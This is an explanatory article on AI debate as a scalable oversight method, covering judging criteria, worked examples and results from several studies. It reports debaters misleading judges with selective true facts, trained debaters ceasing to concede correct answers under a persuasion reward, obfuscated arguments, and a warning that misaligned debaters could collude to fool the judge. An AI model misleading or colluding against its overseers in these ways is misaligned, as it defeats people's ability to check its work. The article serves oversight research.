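# How AI debates are judged: persuasiveness, truth and insight as criteria, and what each makes debaters say

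## How an AI debate works and where the judging criterion enters

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on work that their supervisors cannot fully check alone. *AI safety via debate*, a 2018 paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei at OpenAI, proposed the method. Two AI systems argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge decides which one wins. In training, that decision determines the debaters' reward, the number that a learning algorithm pushes them to increase. The standard the judge uses to decide is the judging criterion, which might be which debater was more convincing, which answer is true, or which debater taught the judge more about the question. These criteria can produce different winners, so they give debaters reasons to say different things.

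Debate is meant to address a problem with human feedback. Developers train AI systems partly by having people rate what the systems produce, which works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. OpenAI's announcement of the paper *AI safety via debate* (2018) named acting in a computer-security environment and coordinating a large set of industrial robots as tasks that people might be unable to judge. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent, hypothetical example, in which an AI agent carries out a project in quantitative social science. A reader of the finished paper may be unable to tell that the agent calculated hundreds of subgroup statistics and then wrote up the most surprising one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones,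 their ratings train a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems when people can't reliably check the work themselves. In debate, a second AI helps by looking for flaws in the first one's work. OpenAI compared the judge to a jury listening to opposing expert witnesses. The jurors lack the experts' knowledge, but they may still be able to tell which expert has the better argument.

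### The 2018 game

The game that Irving and colleagues described has five steps:

1. Two debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. Each debater's reward depends on winning, and one debater's gain is exactly the other's loss.

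The last step makes the game zero-sum, so Bob always gains by exposing Alice's lies. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both behave honestly, but rejected the idea because nobody has a definition of honesty that the judge could apply from outside. If both debaters could win, they might agree on a consistent set of lies.

Theorists predict how trained debaters will behave by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither debater can do better by changing only its own. Developers can try to approach an equilibrium through self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, as the strongest Go programs did. Researchers hoped in 2018 that in every equilibrium of the debate game, both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they could.

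Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, so Alaska now looks right. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them can't think of anything else that could change the judge's mind, and resigns. The debate shouldn't stop as soon as the judge feels sure, because the judge may have felt sure of Bali before anyone mentioned passports.

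This exchange leaves out many relevant points, such as that Bali has nicer beaches, that Alaska is pleasant in summer, and that Hawaii is both warm and inside the United States. The full case for any destination is a tree of points, replies and replies to replies. It is too large to show a judge, so the debate follows a single path through it. That path is informative because the debaters chose it while trying to win. Alice's passport objection was presumably the best one available against Bali, so if it fails, the judge can infer that weaker objections would have failed too. Similarly, an amateur watching two Go professionals cannot evaluate the moves, but can count the score at the end and conclude which player is probably better. The inference requires two strong players who are both trying to win. It also requires a rule that would seem harsh in ordinary conversation. If Alice answers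 Bob's Bali with "Wait, no, Hawaii", she should lose, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska.

A counting problem shows how much work debate saves the judge. Alice states how many primes there are up to an enormous number, 2ⁿ. The judge can test whether one number is prime but cannot test them all, so Alice must also state the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and after about n rounds they disagree about only one number, which the judge tests.

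Irving and colleagues generalised this. H(q, x, y) is true when a judge who has read question q, Alice's statement x and Bob's reply y sides with Alice. Alice can win if there is some x for which the judge sides with her whatever Bob replies, or ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who hears one unopposed system can settle only problems in NP, whose answers are easy to check once someone supplies the evidence.

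### The claim that everything rests on

The theorem assumes perfect players and a judge who never errs on the final small question. For real debates, Irving and colleagues relied on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They said this was an empirical claim, which may hold for some kinds of question and judge but not others. Their own test was a small game in which debaters revealed pixels of a handwritten digit. Later evidence is mixed. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debaters had an advantage when they defended the correct answer to questions about a story. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debates made human judges more accurate but mostly failed to help weaker AI judges.

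There is also a theoretical reason for doubt, the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater may be able to build, with little effort, an argument whose flaw the opponent cannot find with a reasonable amount of work. Li and colleagues give a simple example of when this happens. Alice defends a statistical assumption by arguing that most published papers on the subject support it, and she labels two thirds of them as supportive. If most papers do not in fact support it, at least a sixth of all the papers are mislabeled. Bob can pick a paper at random from Alice's two thirds and will find a mislabeled one at least a quarter of the time (1/6 divided by 2/3), so a few tries will probably expose the lie. But if Alice claims a bare majority, 50 papers out of 99, one false label is enough to overturn her conclusion, and Bob may have to check all 50 to find it.

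Their remedy is a rule under which Bob wins by showing that Alice's argument depends on too little. They prove that for problems that divide into sturdy enough pieces, honest play is each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. But the proof takes the judge's answers to the smallest questions as given, so it offers no protection if rhetoric can sway the judge.

### Where a criterion can sit

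Irving and colleagues suggested telling the judge that "the winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Under this instruction, only true statements count, and the judge ranks them by usefulness. In the holiday debate, "Alaska is colder than Bali" is true but tells the judge nothing new. The passport objection would have been the most useful statement if expedited service had not been available. The instruction leaves open how to weigh a trivial certainty against an important point that is only probably right, and whether a statement should be useful for choosing between the two answers or for understanding the question. Elsewhere in the paper, Irving and colleagues propose a standard of conduct, under which judges are told to punish a debater whose misleading statement the opponent has exposed, even if the original question then goes unanswered.

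The instructions are only one place where a criterion can enter. Another is the formula that turns the verdict into a reward, and a third is the goal that the debaters' own prompts give them. The three need not agree, and in one recent experiment they clearly didn't. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google DeepMind model on mathematics problems using the verdicts of a weaker AI judge (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback). Alice wrote a solution and Bob criticised it. The set-up had these parts:

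| Where the criterion sits | What the researchers put there | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's instructions | Decide only whether Alice's original final answer is correct; ignore persuasive language | Truth |
| Reward | Alice gets the share of eight judge votes that favour Alice, and Bob gets the rest | Persuasiveness |
| Bob's goal, in one version | Act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm solutions that are correct | Truth, and help for the judge |

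If six of the eight votes went to Alice, Alice received a reward of 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The calculation did not use the correct answer. Early in training Bob often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end Bob rarely did. A different prompt, which asked Bob for the strongest possible evidence against Alice, led to the same behaviour, so the reward had overridden the goal written in the prompt.

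A criterion in a debater's prompt may have little effect once training has run for a while, and a criterion in the judge's instructions affects the debaters only by changing the judge's votes. If the judge always recognised the truth, rewarding votes would also reward truth. But where a debater can lead the judge into a mistake, it can be rewarded for arguing something false.

In a study with human debaters from New York University, Michael and colleagues scored judges on accuracy and debaters on how well they persuaded the judge. The judge ended each debate by giving a probability for each answer, and scored the base-2 logarithm of the probability on the correct one, minus 0.05 for every extra round. Ignoring the penalty, a judge who stayed at 50% scored −1, one who put 75% on the correct answer scored about −0.42, and one who was certain and right scored 0. Under this rule, judges do best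 on average by reporting what they believe. Each debater scored the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the answer they defended, whether or not it was correct.

Samuel Bowman, a co-author of that study, described a further consequence in a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. A judge may think one debater answered every point and argued far better, but still stay at 50–50 because the evidence does not establish the answer. An honest verdict, meaning one that reports how likely each answer is to be true, can therefore leave the better performance unrewarded.

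### Assigned sides, chosen sides and consultancy

In the 2018 proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may both defend the same one, so neither has to lie. Most experiments since then have assigned one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one. Irving and colleagues did this in their own test because honesty is the best strategy if an honest player beats every liar, and an experimenter can only find that out by making somebody lie. Bowman gave a different reason when an audience member asked why debate should not work more like peer review, where authors believe what they submit. Bowman said one cannot assume that an AI system picks the side its evidence best supports, which makes debate more like a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are suspect.

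Assigning answers to debaters also limits what they can learn from the reward. A debater assigned the false answer can win only by persuading the judge that it is true, whereas a debater free to choose can improve its chances by first working out which answer is correct.

Some arrangements fall in between. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) studied "open debate", in which one debater defends the answer it would have given anyway and its opponent has to defend the other. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic agree or disagree with the proposed answer. Both debaters could win or both could lose, so the game was not zero-sum.

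To test whether the opponent contributes anything, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI (or, in some studies, a person) argues for one answer and the judge can usually ask questions. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback. Their consultant had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer, and got twice the space per turn so that the judge saw equal amounts of argument in both conditions. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) isolates the value of rebuttal by adding "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither advocate has seen the other's.

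Ordinary consultancy is an easy baseline to beat because it makes the only speaker mislead the judge half the time. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also looked only at cases where the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen, which was correct 71% to 88% of the time, depending on the type of task. But judges found the consultant as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they caught wrong choices much more often, though they also doubted correct ones somewhat more.

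### Training with debate and deciding by debate

Most of these experiments used debate only to reach a decision. The researchers prompted already trained models to argue and counted how often the judge got the answer right. No model was trained on the verdict, so the reward formula had no effect. Khan and colleagues reproduced part of the pressure of training by generating up to 32 versions of an argument and keeping the one a separate model rated most persuasive.

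Debate can be used to train a system or to reach a decision directly. Irving and colleagues noted that a trained system can stop after step two of the game and give its answer, because the arguments have already shaped its answers during training. In a blog post with the same title as the 2026 DeepMind paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton apply this to their own system, keeping Alice's first response and discarding the rest. They compare Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney and accept that he may lie, so long as Alice's first answer is correct and well-behaved. Bob's lies are a bigger problem when someone relies on the debate itself to reach a decision, since a false objection that persuades the judge produces a wrong decision. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also warn that if the two systems are already misaligned, they could easily collude to fool the judge. They recommend training the models to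 debate before using them this way.

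## Persuasiveness, truth and insight compared on one example

Suppose a buyer wants to know whether a used car is worth buying. Alice argues that it is, Bob argues that it isn't, and both know everything about the car. The buyer is the judge and knows only what they say. Alice and Bob choose which facts to mention based on what they gain by mentioning them, so the facts the buyer hears depend on the judging criterion.

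### Three definitions

Persuasiveness is how often a debater gets the judge to choose the answer it defends. Khan and colleagues measured it as a win rate, the share of questions on which this happens. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so they also had the debaters swap answers and averaged the two win rates. A debater whose average is above one half is more persuasive than its opponent. Calculating the win rate doesn't require knowing the right answers, so developers could use it on questions that nobody can answer. In a single debate, the reward for persuasiveness is 1 for the debater whose answer the judge picks and 0 for the other. If the judge gives probabilities, each debater can instead receive the probability the judge gives its answer.

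Truth is harder to turn into a reward. Developers with an answer key can reward a debater for bringing the judge to the right verdict. Kenton and colleagues did this with Bob in a side experiment in 2026, but they point out that anyone with such a key would train on it and skip the judge. Where debate is needed, judging by truth therefore has to mean an honest verdict, in which the judge hears the debate and picks the answer it thinks most likely to be true. An honest verdict can still be wrong, because it depends on what the judge has heard.

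Insight is an improvement in the judge's understanding of the question. It is "felt" if the judge rates how much it learned and "measured" if somebody tests the judge. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, mention one such test, an exam the judge takes before and after the debate. For the car, the exam could have five questions, one for each fact that affects whether it is a good buy. A debater's reward would then be the number of questions the judge can answer only because of what that debater said.

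### The car

The car has a new engine and a low price, but it also has rust, a past crash and worn brakes. Writing probabilities as log-odds makes it easier to say how much each fact matters. The odds are the probability that the car is a good buy divided by the probability that it isn't, and the log-odds are the base-2 logarithm of the odds. Each doubling of the odds adds 1, so 0 means even odds (50%), +1 means odds of 2 to 1 (67%), and −2 means odds of 1 to 4 (20%).

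On this scale, independent pieces of evidence add up. The new engine counts +3 if new engines are eight times as common among good buys as among bad ones, since 2³ is 8. The low price counts +1, and each of the three defects counts −2. Other facts, such as the previous owner's name, count 0. Facts are independent if one doesn't make another more likely, either among good buys or among bad buys. Real cars won't fit this perfectly, since a crash can damage the brakes. The arithmetic comes from a model by Kovařík and Carey, who consider independence a reasonable approximation for choosing a car.

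The buyer starts at 0. Anyone who knew all five facts would reach

0 + 3 + 1 − 2 − 2 − 2 = −2,

which is a 20% chance of a good buy. "Not a good buy" is therefore the right verdict, although one in five cars like this would turn out well.

Alice and Bob may state only true facts. Kovařík and Carey make the same assumption, on the grounds that lying doesn't pay if the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can check it. The buyer also takes each fact at face value, without wondering why the debater picked it. Each debater then does best by stating its strongest facts first:

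| Facts per side | Alice has said | Bob has said | Log-odds | Chance of a good buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | New engine | Rust | +3 − 2 = +1 | 67% |
| Two | New engine, low price | Rust, crash | +4 − 4 = 0 | 50% |
| Three | New engine, low price, something irrelevant | Rust, crash, brakes | +4 − 6 = −2 | 20% |

With one fact from each debater, the buyer wrongly decides that the car is a good buy. With two each, the buyer can't decide. The buyer reaches the right answer only with three each. Alice says something irrelevant in her third turn because every relevant fact she has left would hurt her case.

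Bob's case is stronger overall, 6 against 4, but it is spread over three facts, while most of Alice's comes from one. If each side can present only one fact, the buyer compares only the best fact from each, and Alice wins 3 to 2. The buyer would still end at 67% if the car had thirty defects of this size instead of three.

Bob could try to get around the limit by claiming that the car has three serious defects. If the buyer gave this claim its full weight of −6 and weighed it against Alice's point about the engine, the total would be −3, or 11%. If Alice could also combine her two points, the total would be the correct −2. Kovařík and Carey acknowledge that their model leaves out such high-level claims, and think that allowing them would often make debates more efficient. But the buyer would have to trust Bob's summary or find time to check it.

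A summary also gives Alice something to attack. In the game Irving and colleagues proposed, a debater needs to find a flaw in only one of the opponent's points. Alice could show that the brakes are barely worn and claim victory, even though the rust and the crash together still outweigh the new engine. Irving and colleagues saw this problem with arguments that add up several weak pieces of evidence, and suggested making debaters state how confident they are in each point. An opponent could then attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it. They also warned that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

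### An honest verdict still rewards leaving out the rust

Suppose the buyer now judges only whether the car is a good buy, not who was more convincing. Alice should still choose the same facts. She has to defend "good buy", so under both criteria she wins if the buyer ends up more than 50% confident that the car is a good buy, and loses if that confidence is below 50%.

The same holds if Alice's reward is the buyer's probability. In the one-fact debate, she gets 0.67 by mentioning the engine. If she volunteered the rust instead and Bob mentioned the crash, the buyer would end at −4 and she would get 0.06. The buyer would report an honest belief in both cases, but this criterion requires only the judge to be honest. With assigned sides, each debater is still rewarded for moving the judge's belief in one direction.

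The two criteria lead to the same choice about whether to mention the rust. They lead to different results in the case Bowman described, where one debater argues far better but leaves the judge's belief unchanged.

Khan and colleagues told the judge in their experiment to choose the answer "most likely to be correct", and used the same choices to measure persuasiveness, calculating it from how often the judge chose each debater's answer. In the version where the judge could ask questions, they also told the debaters that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty". Software checked whether the debaters' quotations appeared in the story. This exposed invented quotations, but a debater could still choose real ones that gave a false impression.

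A debater can mislead a judge using only true facts. In Irving and colleagues' handwritten-digit game, debaters chose which pixels to show the judge. They could not lie about a pixel, and they could reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit's strokes. Dishonest debaters found it particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues thought this was probably because an honest debater could not show the judge an empty spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

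### Choosing sides doesn't fix the short debate

The problem may be that someone has to defend "good buy". The 2018 proposal avoids this by letting debaters choose what to defend. Suppose Alice and Bob each begin by naming any probability, and the one whose number is closer to the buyer's final belief wins. Each debater's reward is the opponent's distance from that belief minus their own.

When each side can mention one fact, both debaters should say 67%. Suppose Bob gives the correct answer, 20%, while Alice says 67%. Alice now wants the buyer's belief to be high, so she mentions the engine, and Bob wants it to be low, so he mentions a defect. The buyer ends at 67%. Alice's number matches that belief exactly and Bob's is off by 47 percentage points, so Bob loses by 0.47. Bob would also lose if he named a number above 67%, because Alice would then argue for the lower figure and the buyer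 would still end at 67%. Kovařík and Carey prove that, with independent evidence, the only equilibrium is for both debaters to name the belief the judge would reach after hearing each side's best facts.

When debaters choose their own answers, neither therefore has to defend a losing one, but both still have to predict what the judge will believe. In the three-fact debate, they predict 20% and both tell the truth. In the one-fact debate, both give the same wrong answer. Once they agree, their rewards are equal whatever they say next, so neither gains anything by mentioning the rust.

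Bob might do better to say that one fact each isn't enough to settle the question. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. Their example is a long board game that the debaters have only 100 moves to resolve. Alice says the game will take longer, then tries to hold out for 100 moves while Bob tries to win. If she succeeds, she has shown that the debate was too short. The car debate has no such test, so Bob would have to use his one turn to say that there are more defects than he has time to list, and the buyer would have to take his word for it. Judges could also be too generous to such answers, and debate would be useless if the best strategy were always to argue that nobody can know.

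### What insight would reward

If the buyer hears only about the rust, the log-odds are −2, so the buyer thinks there is a 20% chance of a good buy. Someone who knew all five facts would think the same. This debate would therefore get full marks under a criterion that scored only the accuracy of the buyer's belief.

But the buyer knows only one of the five relevant facts. The belief is right only because the effects of the other four, the engine, the price, the crash and the brakes, cancel out (+3 + 1 − 2 − 2 = 0), so it can become wrong when any of them changes. If the seller offers to repair the brakes, which would remove their −2, a fully informed buyer would move from 20% to 50%. The buyer who has heard only about the rust doesn't know that the brakes need repair, and can't say whether the car is safe to drive home.

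The five facts allow 32 possible selections, including none and all of them. Four selections leave the buyer's probability at exactly 20%: the rust alone, the crash alone, the brakes alone, and all five facts together. Although the probability is the same in all four cases, the buyer would score 1 out of 5 on the five-question exam with any one of those three facts alone and 5 out of 5 with all five.

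A buyer can understand more and still have a less accurate belief. After the two-fact debate in the table, the buyer knows four of the five facts and is at 50%. The buyer who knows only about the rust is at 20%, which is correct. Someone making one decision about one car might reasonably prefer the single fact, but would have no way to know it was the right one to pick. The four facts are worth more to someone who expects to negotiate or compare this car with another.

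Rewarding insight would change what Alice says when she knows something Bob doesn't. Suppose each side may state three facts, but only Alice knows about the crash. If she is trying to win the verdict, she mentions the engine, the price and something irrelevant, such as the previous owner's name. Bob mentions the rust and the brakes and then runs out of useful facts. The buyer never learns about the crash and ends at 0, or 50%. If Alice is instead rewarded for the number of exam questions she enables the buyer to answer, she earns a point for disclosing the crash and nothing for naming the previous owner. The buyer then hears all five useful facts and reaches 20%.

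Rewarding insight doesn't always lead to better verdicts. The exam gives equal credit for each fact, so in a one-fact debate Alice could mention the engine and Bob the low price, and each would earn a point. The buyer would then be at +4, or 94%, which is further from the truth than the 67% that ordinary competition produces. An exam could give more credit for some facts than for others, but whoever wrote it would need to know which facts mattered. Asking the buyer to rate the debate avoids this problem, but a buyer who has heard only about the rust doesn't know what is missing and may feel well informed.

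### Instructions and rewards in published work

Actual studies have usually combined criteria. The table describes how five pieces of work set up their debates, and doesn't cover their results.

| Work | Instruction or incentive for the judge | Reward or goal for the debaters | Sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 proposal | Pick whoever gave the most true, useful information | Win the judge's decision; zero-sum | Chosen |
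| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | Give probabilities; score higher for more probability on the correct answer and lower for extra rounds | Logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to their own answer | Assigned |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Choose the answer most likely to be correct; trust only verified quotations | No training reward; instruction to persuade, with selection of the most persuasive drafts in some versions | Assigned |
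| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | For AI judges: evaluate the quality of the arguments and determine which statement is correct | No training reward; instruction to put winning first and never concede | Assigned |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Decide whether Alice's original final answer is correct; ignore persuasive language | Alice gets her share of eight judge votes and Bob gets the rest, with penalties for faulty format or excess length | Alice chooses her answer; Bob gains if the judge rejects it |

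All five have the judge consider truth in some way and have the debaters try to win the judge over. This combination gives an assigned debater in Alice's position no reason to mention the rust on her car.

Labeling the criterion "truth" would also hide some complications in the instructions. In the 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues, the judge was supposed to consider only the final answer, but it also had to mark a solution wrong if it relied on an advanced outside result without proving it, so a correct answer could lose. Alice was told that the judge "must be convinced" and that both her reasoning and her answer were critical to the decision.

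Carro and colleagues gave some of their AI judges an artificial prior belief, which was false in about half the cases, and told them to rely on that belief and the debate instead of their general knowledge. The researchers needed this setup to study whether debate corrects mistaken beliefs. But a judge that followed its instructions perfectly could still choose a statement it would have rejected if asked directly, so its verdict was honest only within its assigned role.

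Human judges may also misunderstand what they are supposed to report. During training, Khan and colleagues showed their judges a score designed to encourage accurate probabilities, but many judges thought the way to score well was to claim maximum confidence every time. The researchers removed the score, told the judges to match their stated confidence to how often they were right, and had them practice this for an hour or two with a training game.

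None of the five rewarded debaters for improving the judge's understanding. The 2018 instruction comes closest, but Irving and colleagues didn't test it in their digit experiment. In that experiment, the judge was an image classifier, and the debater whose digit scored higher won.

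## Which facts competing debaters reveal and which they leave out

The car arithmetic belongs to a larger model, which Kovařík and Carey call feature debate. They wanted a game simple enough to prove theorems about, so their debaters do nothing except disclose facts. The world is a long list of features, each with a value from 0 to 1, and a question asks for a number from 0 to 1 that depends on some of them. The game has four steps:

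1. Alice and Bob, who know every feature, each name an answer at the same time.
2. They take turns revealing features, in an order set by chance, until each has revealed N of them.
3. The judge, who knows how common each combination of features is, updates on what they revealed and reaches a final belief.
4. As in the car debate with chosen answers, each debater receives the opponent's distance from that belief minus their own.

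Debaters who want the reward will give the true answer only if they expect the judge to reach it. The judge's conclusion depends on which features the debaters reveal.

### What the unspoken facts add up to

For a yes-or-no question with independent evidence, the judge's log-odds after hearing n features are

log-odds = p₀ + ev₁ + ev₂ + … + evₙ

where p₀ is the log-odds before the debate and evⱼ is the weight of feature j:

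evⱼ = log [ P(feature j, if the answer is yes) / P(feature j, if the answer is no) ]

When the debaters disagree, each reveals its strongest facts, so the judge ends at p₀ plus the best N facts on one side minus the best N on the other. A fully informed judge would also count the remaining facts, so the judge's error equals the difference between what the two sides left unsaid. If those facts balance, the judge is right even when many are missing. In the one-fact car debate, Alice left out facts worth 1 and Bob left out facts worth 4, so the buyer's log-odds ended 3 too high.

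Kovařík and Carey show how a judge could bound this error. If debaters state their strongest facts first, no fact they leave out is stronger than the last one they stated. Suppose at most 12 facts matter, each debater has stated five, and the last fact from each had a weight of 0.5. At most two facts remain, so the true log-odds are within 1 of the judge's. A judge at 80% then knows that the full evidence would support something between 67% and 89%. But the judge needs to know how many facts matter. If the number could be 50, the bound grows to 20, which is too wide to tell the judge much about the error.

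### One turn too few

Without independence, the results are more extreme. Kovařík and Carey prove that if the answer depends on at most N features, a debate in which each debater has N turns leads the judge to the truth. Either debater can reveal all the relevant features alone, so a debater with the right answer can always bring the judge to it. If the answer depends on N + 1 features, the error can be as large as 1, the maximum, and for some questions it averages one half. They describe three kinds of question where debate fails in this way, each resembling a familiar way that real debates go wrong.

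Debate can leave the judge far from the truth when the claim is a conjunction, which is true only if all its parts are true. Suppose the question is whether a lottery ticket matches all four winning digits, each digit had a one in ten chance of matching, and all four do match. Alice has three turns and shows three matching digits. Bob has no reason to show the fourth, so he reveals something irrelevant, such as the ticket's color. The judge ends at 10%, so that is the best answer for both debaters to give at the start. With a fourth turn, Alice could have shown the last digit, and the judge would have reached 100%. The error grows as matches become rarer. If each digit were replaced by a symbol with a million possible values, the judge would end at one in a million for a winning ticket.

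In an exclusive-or question, each fact can flip the answer. Suppose a lamp is on when an odd number of its three switches are up, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down. A judge who knows only two of the positions stays at 50%. Alice and Bob have two turns each, so neither can reveal all three switches alone, and either can keep the judge at 50% by talking about something else. The best answer is therefore 50%, and a debater who correctly says that the lamp is on loses to one who says it can't be known.

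A small change makes the judge's confidence swing sharply. Suppose switches are down 99% of the time, but these three are all up. The judge starts out 3% confident that the lamp is on, moves to 98% after hearing about one raised switch, and drops to 1% after hearing about a second. If each debater has only one turn, the judge ends at 98% when the debater arguing for "on" speaks last, and at 3% when the debater arguing for "off" does.

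Kovařík and Carey suggest treating a large change in rewards when the speakers swap order as a warning sign that the debate is probably not tracking the truth. In their model, the largest error among the best available answers is at least half the difference in rewards between the two orders. But a debate can pass this test and still fail to track the truth. In the lottery ticket example, the judge ends at 10% in either order. Kovařík and Carey also note that real debates may favor the first speaker, because people anchor on what they hear first.

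The last kind is distracting evidence. Suppose the question is whether a bridge can carry a truck. It can if both supports are sound. Each had an even chance of being sound, and both are. Alice has three turns and speaks last, so she seems to have a turn to spare. But Bob points out that one of the cables is missing, which is so rare that the judge hadn't considered it, and the judge's confidence drops to almost zero. Alice has to spend a turn explaining that engineers replaced the cable with a stronger one. Bob then points out a cracked bolt, and Alice has to explain that a clamp holds it. She uses her last turn to show that one support is sound, and the judge ends at 50%.

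Everything Bob said was true, but none of it affected whether the bridge was safe. The passport problem and the expedited service in the holiday debate are another example of a true objection and its answer. Bob's tactic differs from an obfuscated argument because Alice knows exactly how to answer him and only lacks the time. Kovařík and Carey describe a worse version, in which a single objection takes several turns to answer.

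In each of these examples, one more fact can overturn the judge's belief. The results are better when the influence of facts shrinks at a known rate. Suppose the first feature can shift the answer by at most half its range, the second by a quarter, the third by an eighth, and so on. Kovařík and Carey prove that after N turns each, the error is at most the range divided by 2^√N, with √N rounded down. After 16 turns each, the error is at most a sixteenth of the range, even if each statement reveals only one bit of a feature.

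### Learning from what nobody says

Kovařík and Carey's judge, like the car buyer, takes every fact at face value. A more suspicious judge would have got the lottery ticket right by considering what Bob left out. Bob was arguing that the ticket had lost, and he knew all four digits, so revealing a single mismatch would have won him the debate. He talked about the color instead, so the fourth digit must have matched. The same reasoning applies to the lamp. Once Alice has revealed two switches, one position of the third would help Bob. If he has a turn left and doesn't reveal the third switch, it is in the other position.

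Economists have studied this kind of inference since the early 1980s. Suppose a product has a quality grade from 1 to 5, all equally common, and the seller can prove the grade or say nothing. If buyers assumed that silence meant an average product, grade 3, sellers with a 4 or 5 would prove it. Silence would then mean grades 1 to 3, with an average of 2, so sellers with a 3 would prove their grade too. By the same reasoning, so would sellers with a 2. Only sellers with a 1 would stay silent, and buyers would take silence to mean grade 1. Economists call this unraveling. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) says the result holds when the seller can prove any true claim, and traces it to Grossman and Milgrom, who each published it in 1981.

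Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between informed parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that a single party may be enough if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated, knows which variables matter and knows what that party wants. If the decision-maker is naive or badly informed, adding competitors is not generally enough. However, competition can reduce or even remove the need for sophistication and prior knowledge if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the decision-maker is trying to serve the parties' welfare. In other settings, the decision-maker needs both competition and skepticism.

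The encyclopedia article *Paul Milgrom* gives conditions under which adversarial litigation leads even a naive judge to the truth. The parties must be equally well informed, both must have verifiable evidence that demonstrates the truth, and one of them must prefer the decision that the judge would make with full information. That party can then present the evidence. Kovařík and Carey give a similar reason why long enough debates work, and both arguments require enough time. A zero-sum AI debate easily meets the condition on preferences because the debaters have opposed interests, but equal information and enough time are harder to guarantee.

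Skeptical judges can safely treat silence as bad news only if they know that the silent party had something to say. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose quality test occasionally comes back inconclusive. The seller announces good results and keeps quiet about bad ones, so buyers can't tell the bad ones from the inconclusive ones. If half of all products are good and one test in five is inconclusive, then one silent seller in six has a good product. Buyers who reason perfectly will therefore slightly overvalue a product that the seller knows is bad. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, this is a common result when buyers don't know how much evidence sellers have and sellers can't prove that they have none.

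What debaters reveal also depends on the form of the verdict. In *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022), the receiver chooses from a limited number of actions, so small changes in belief often don't change the choice. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a buyer will buy if the expected quality is at least 60. A seller can prove that a product is "at least 20". Such products average 60, so the buyer will buy any of them, even those below 60 that a fully informed buyer would refuse. Sellers of excellent products have no reason to say more, since they have already made the sale.

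A judge who only picks a winner is in a similar position to this buyer. If the judge instead gives probabilities and rewards debaters accordingly, a debater with excellent evidence gains by showing all of it, so the judge can be more suspicious of debaters who don't. An equally informed opponent would also help, by proving that the quality was only 30.

### Rules for a judge who can hear only two arguments

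When time is short, a debater may leave out a fact because it hurts their case or because there was no room for it. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) worked out how a judge can make the best use of a limited number of arguments. In their model, five equally important points each favor one of two debaters, and the debater with at least three should win. Both debaters know all five. They can't lie or raise points that favor the other side, and they can present only two arguments between them. The judge announces in advance which combinations of arguments will win. The best rule is the one that gives the wrong decision in the fewest of the 32 possible ways the points can fall.

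| Format | Best rule | Wrong decisions out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Only one debater speaks | The speaker wins by showing two of points 1, 2 and 3, or both 4 and 5 | 4 |
| Both speak at the same time | With the points in a circle, debater 1 wins unless debater 2 names a neighbor of debater 1's point | 5 on average |
| One speaks and the other replies | Each opening argument has its own list of adequate replies | 3 |

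Suppose a single speaker should win only if at least three of five points are favorable. A judge who accepted any two favorable points as enough would make 10 wrong decisions, one for each case in which exactly two points are favorable. The judge can instead divide the points into a group of three and a group of two, and require both favorable points to come from the same group. This reduces the wrong decisions to four, because only four of the 10 possible pairs fall within one group. A speaker with three favorable points always has such a pair, so a speaker who deserves to win still can.

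Under the best rule, a reply must fit the argument it answers. If the first debater opens with point 1, the second can win only by replying with point 2. If the second debater replies with point 4 or 5 instead, the judge can be certain that the first debater deserves to win. Point 4 is worth as much as point 2, but a debater who uses it shows that point 2 was not available.

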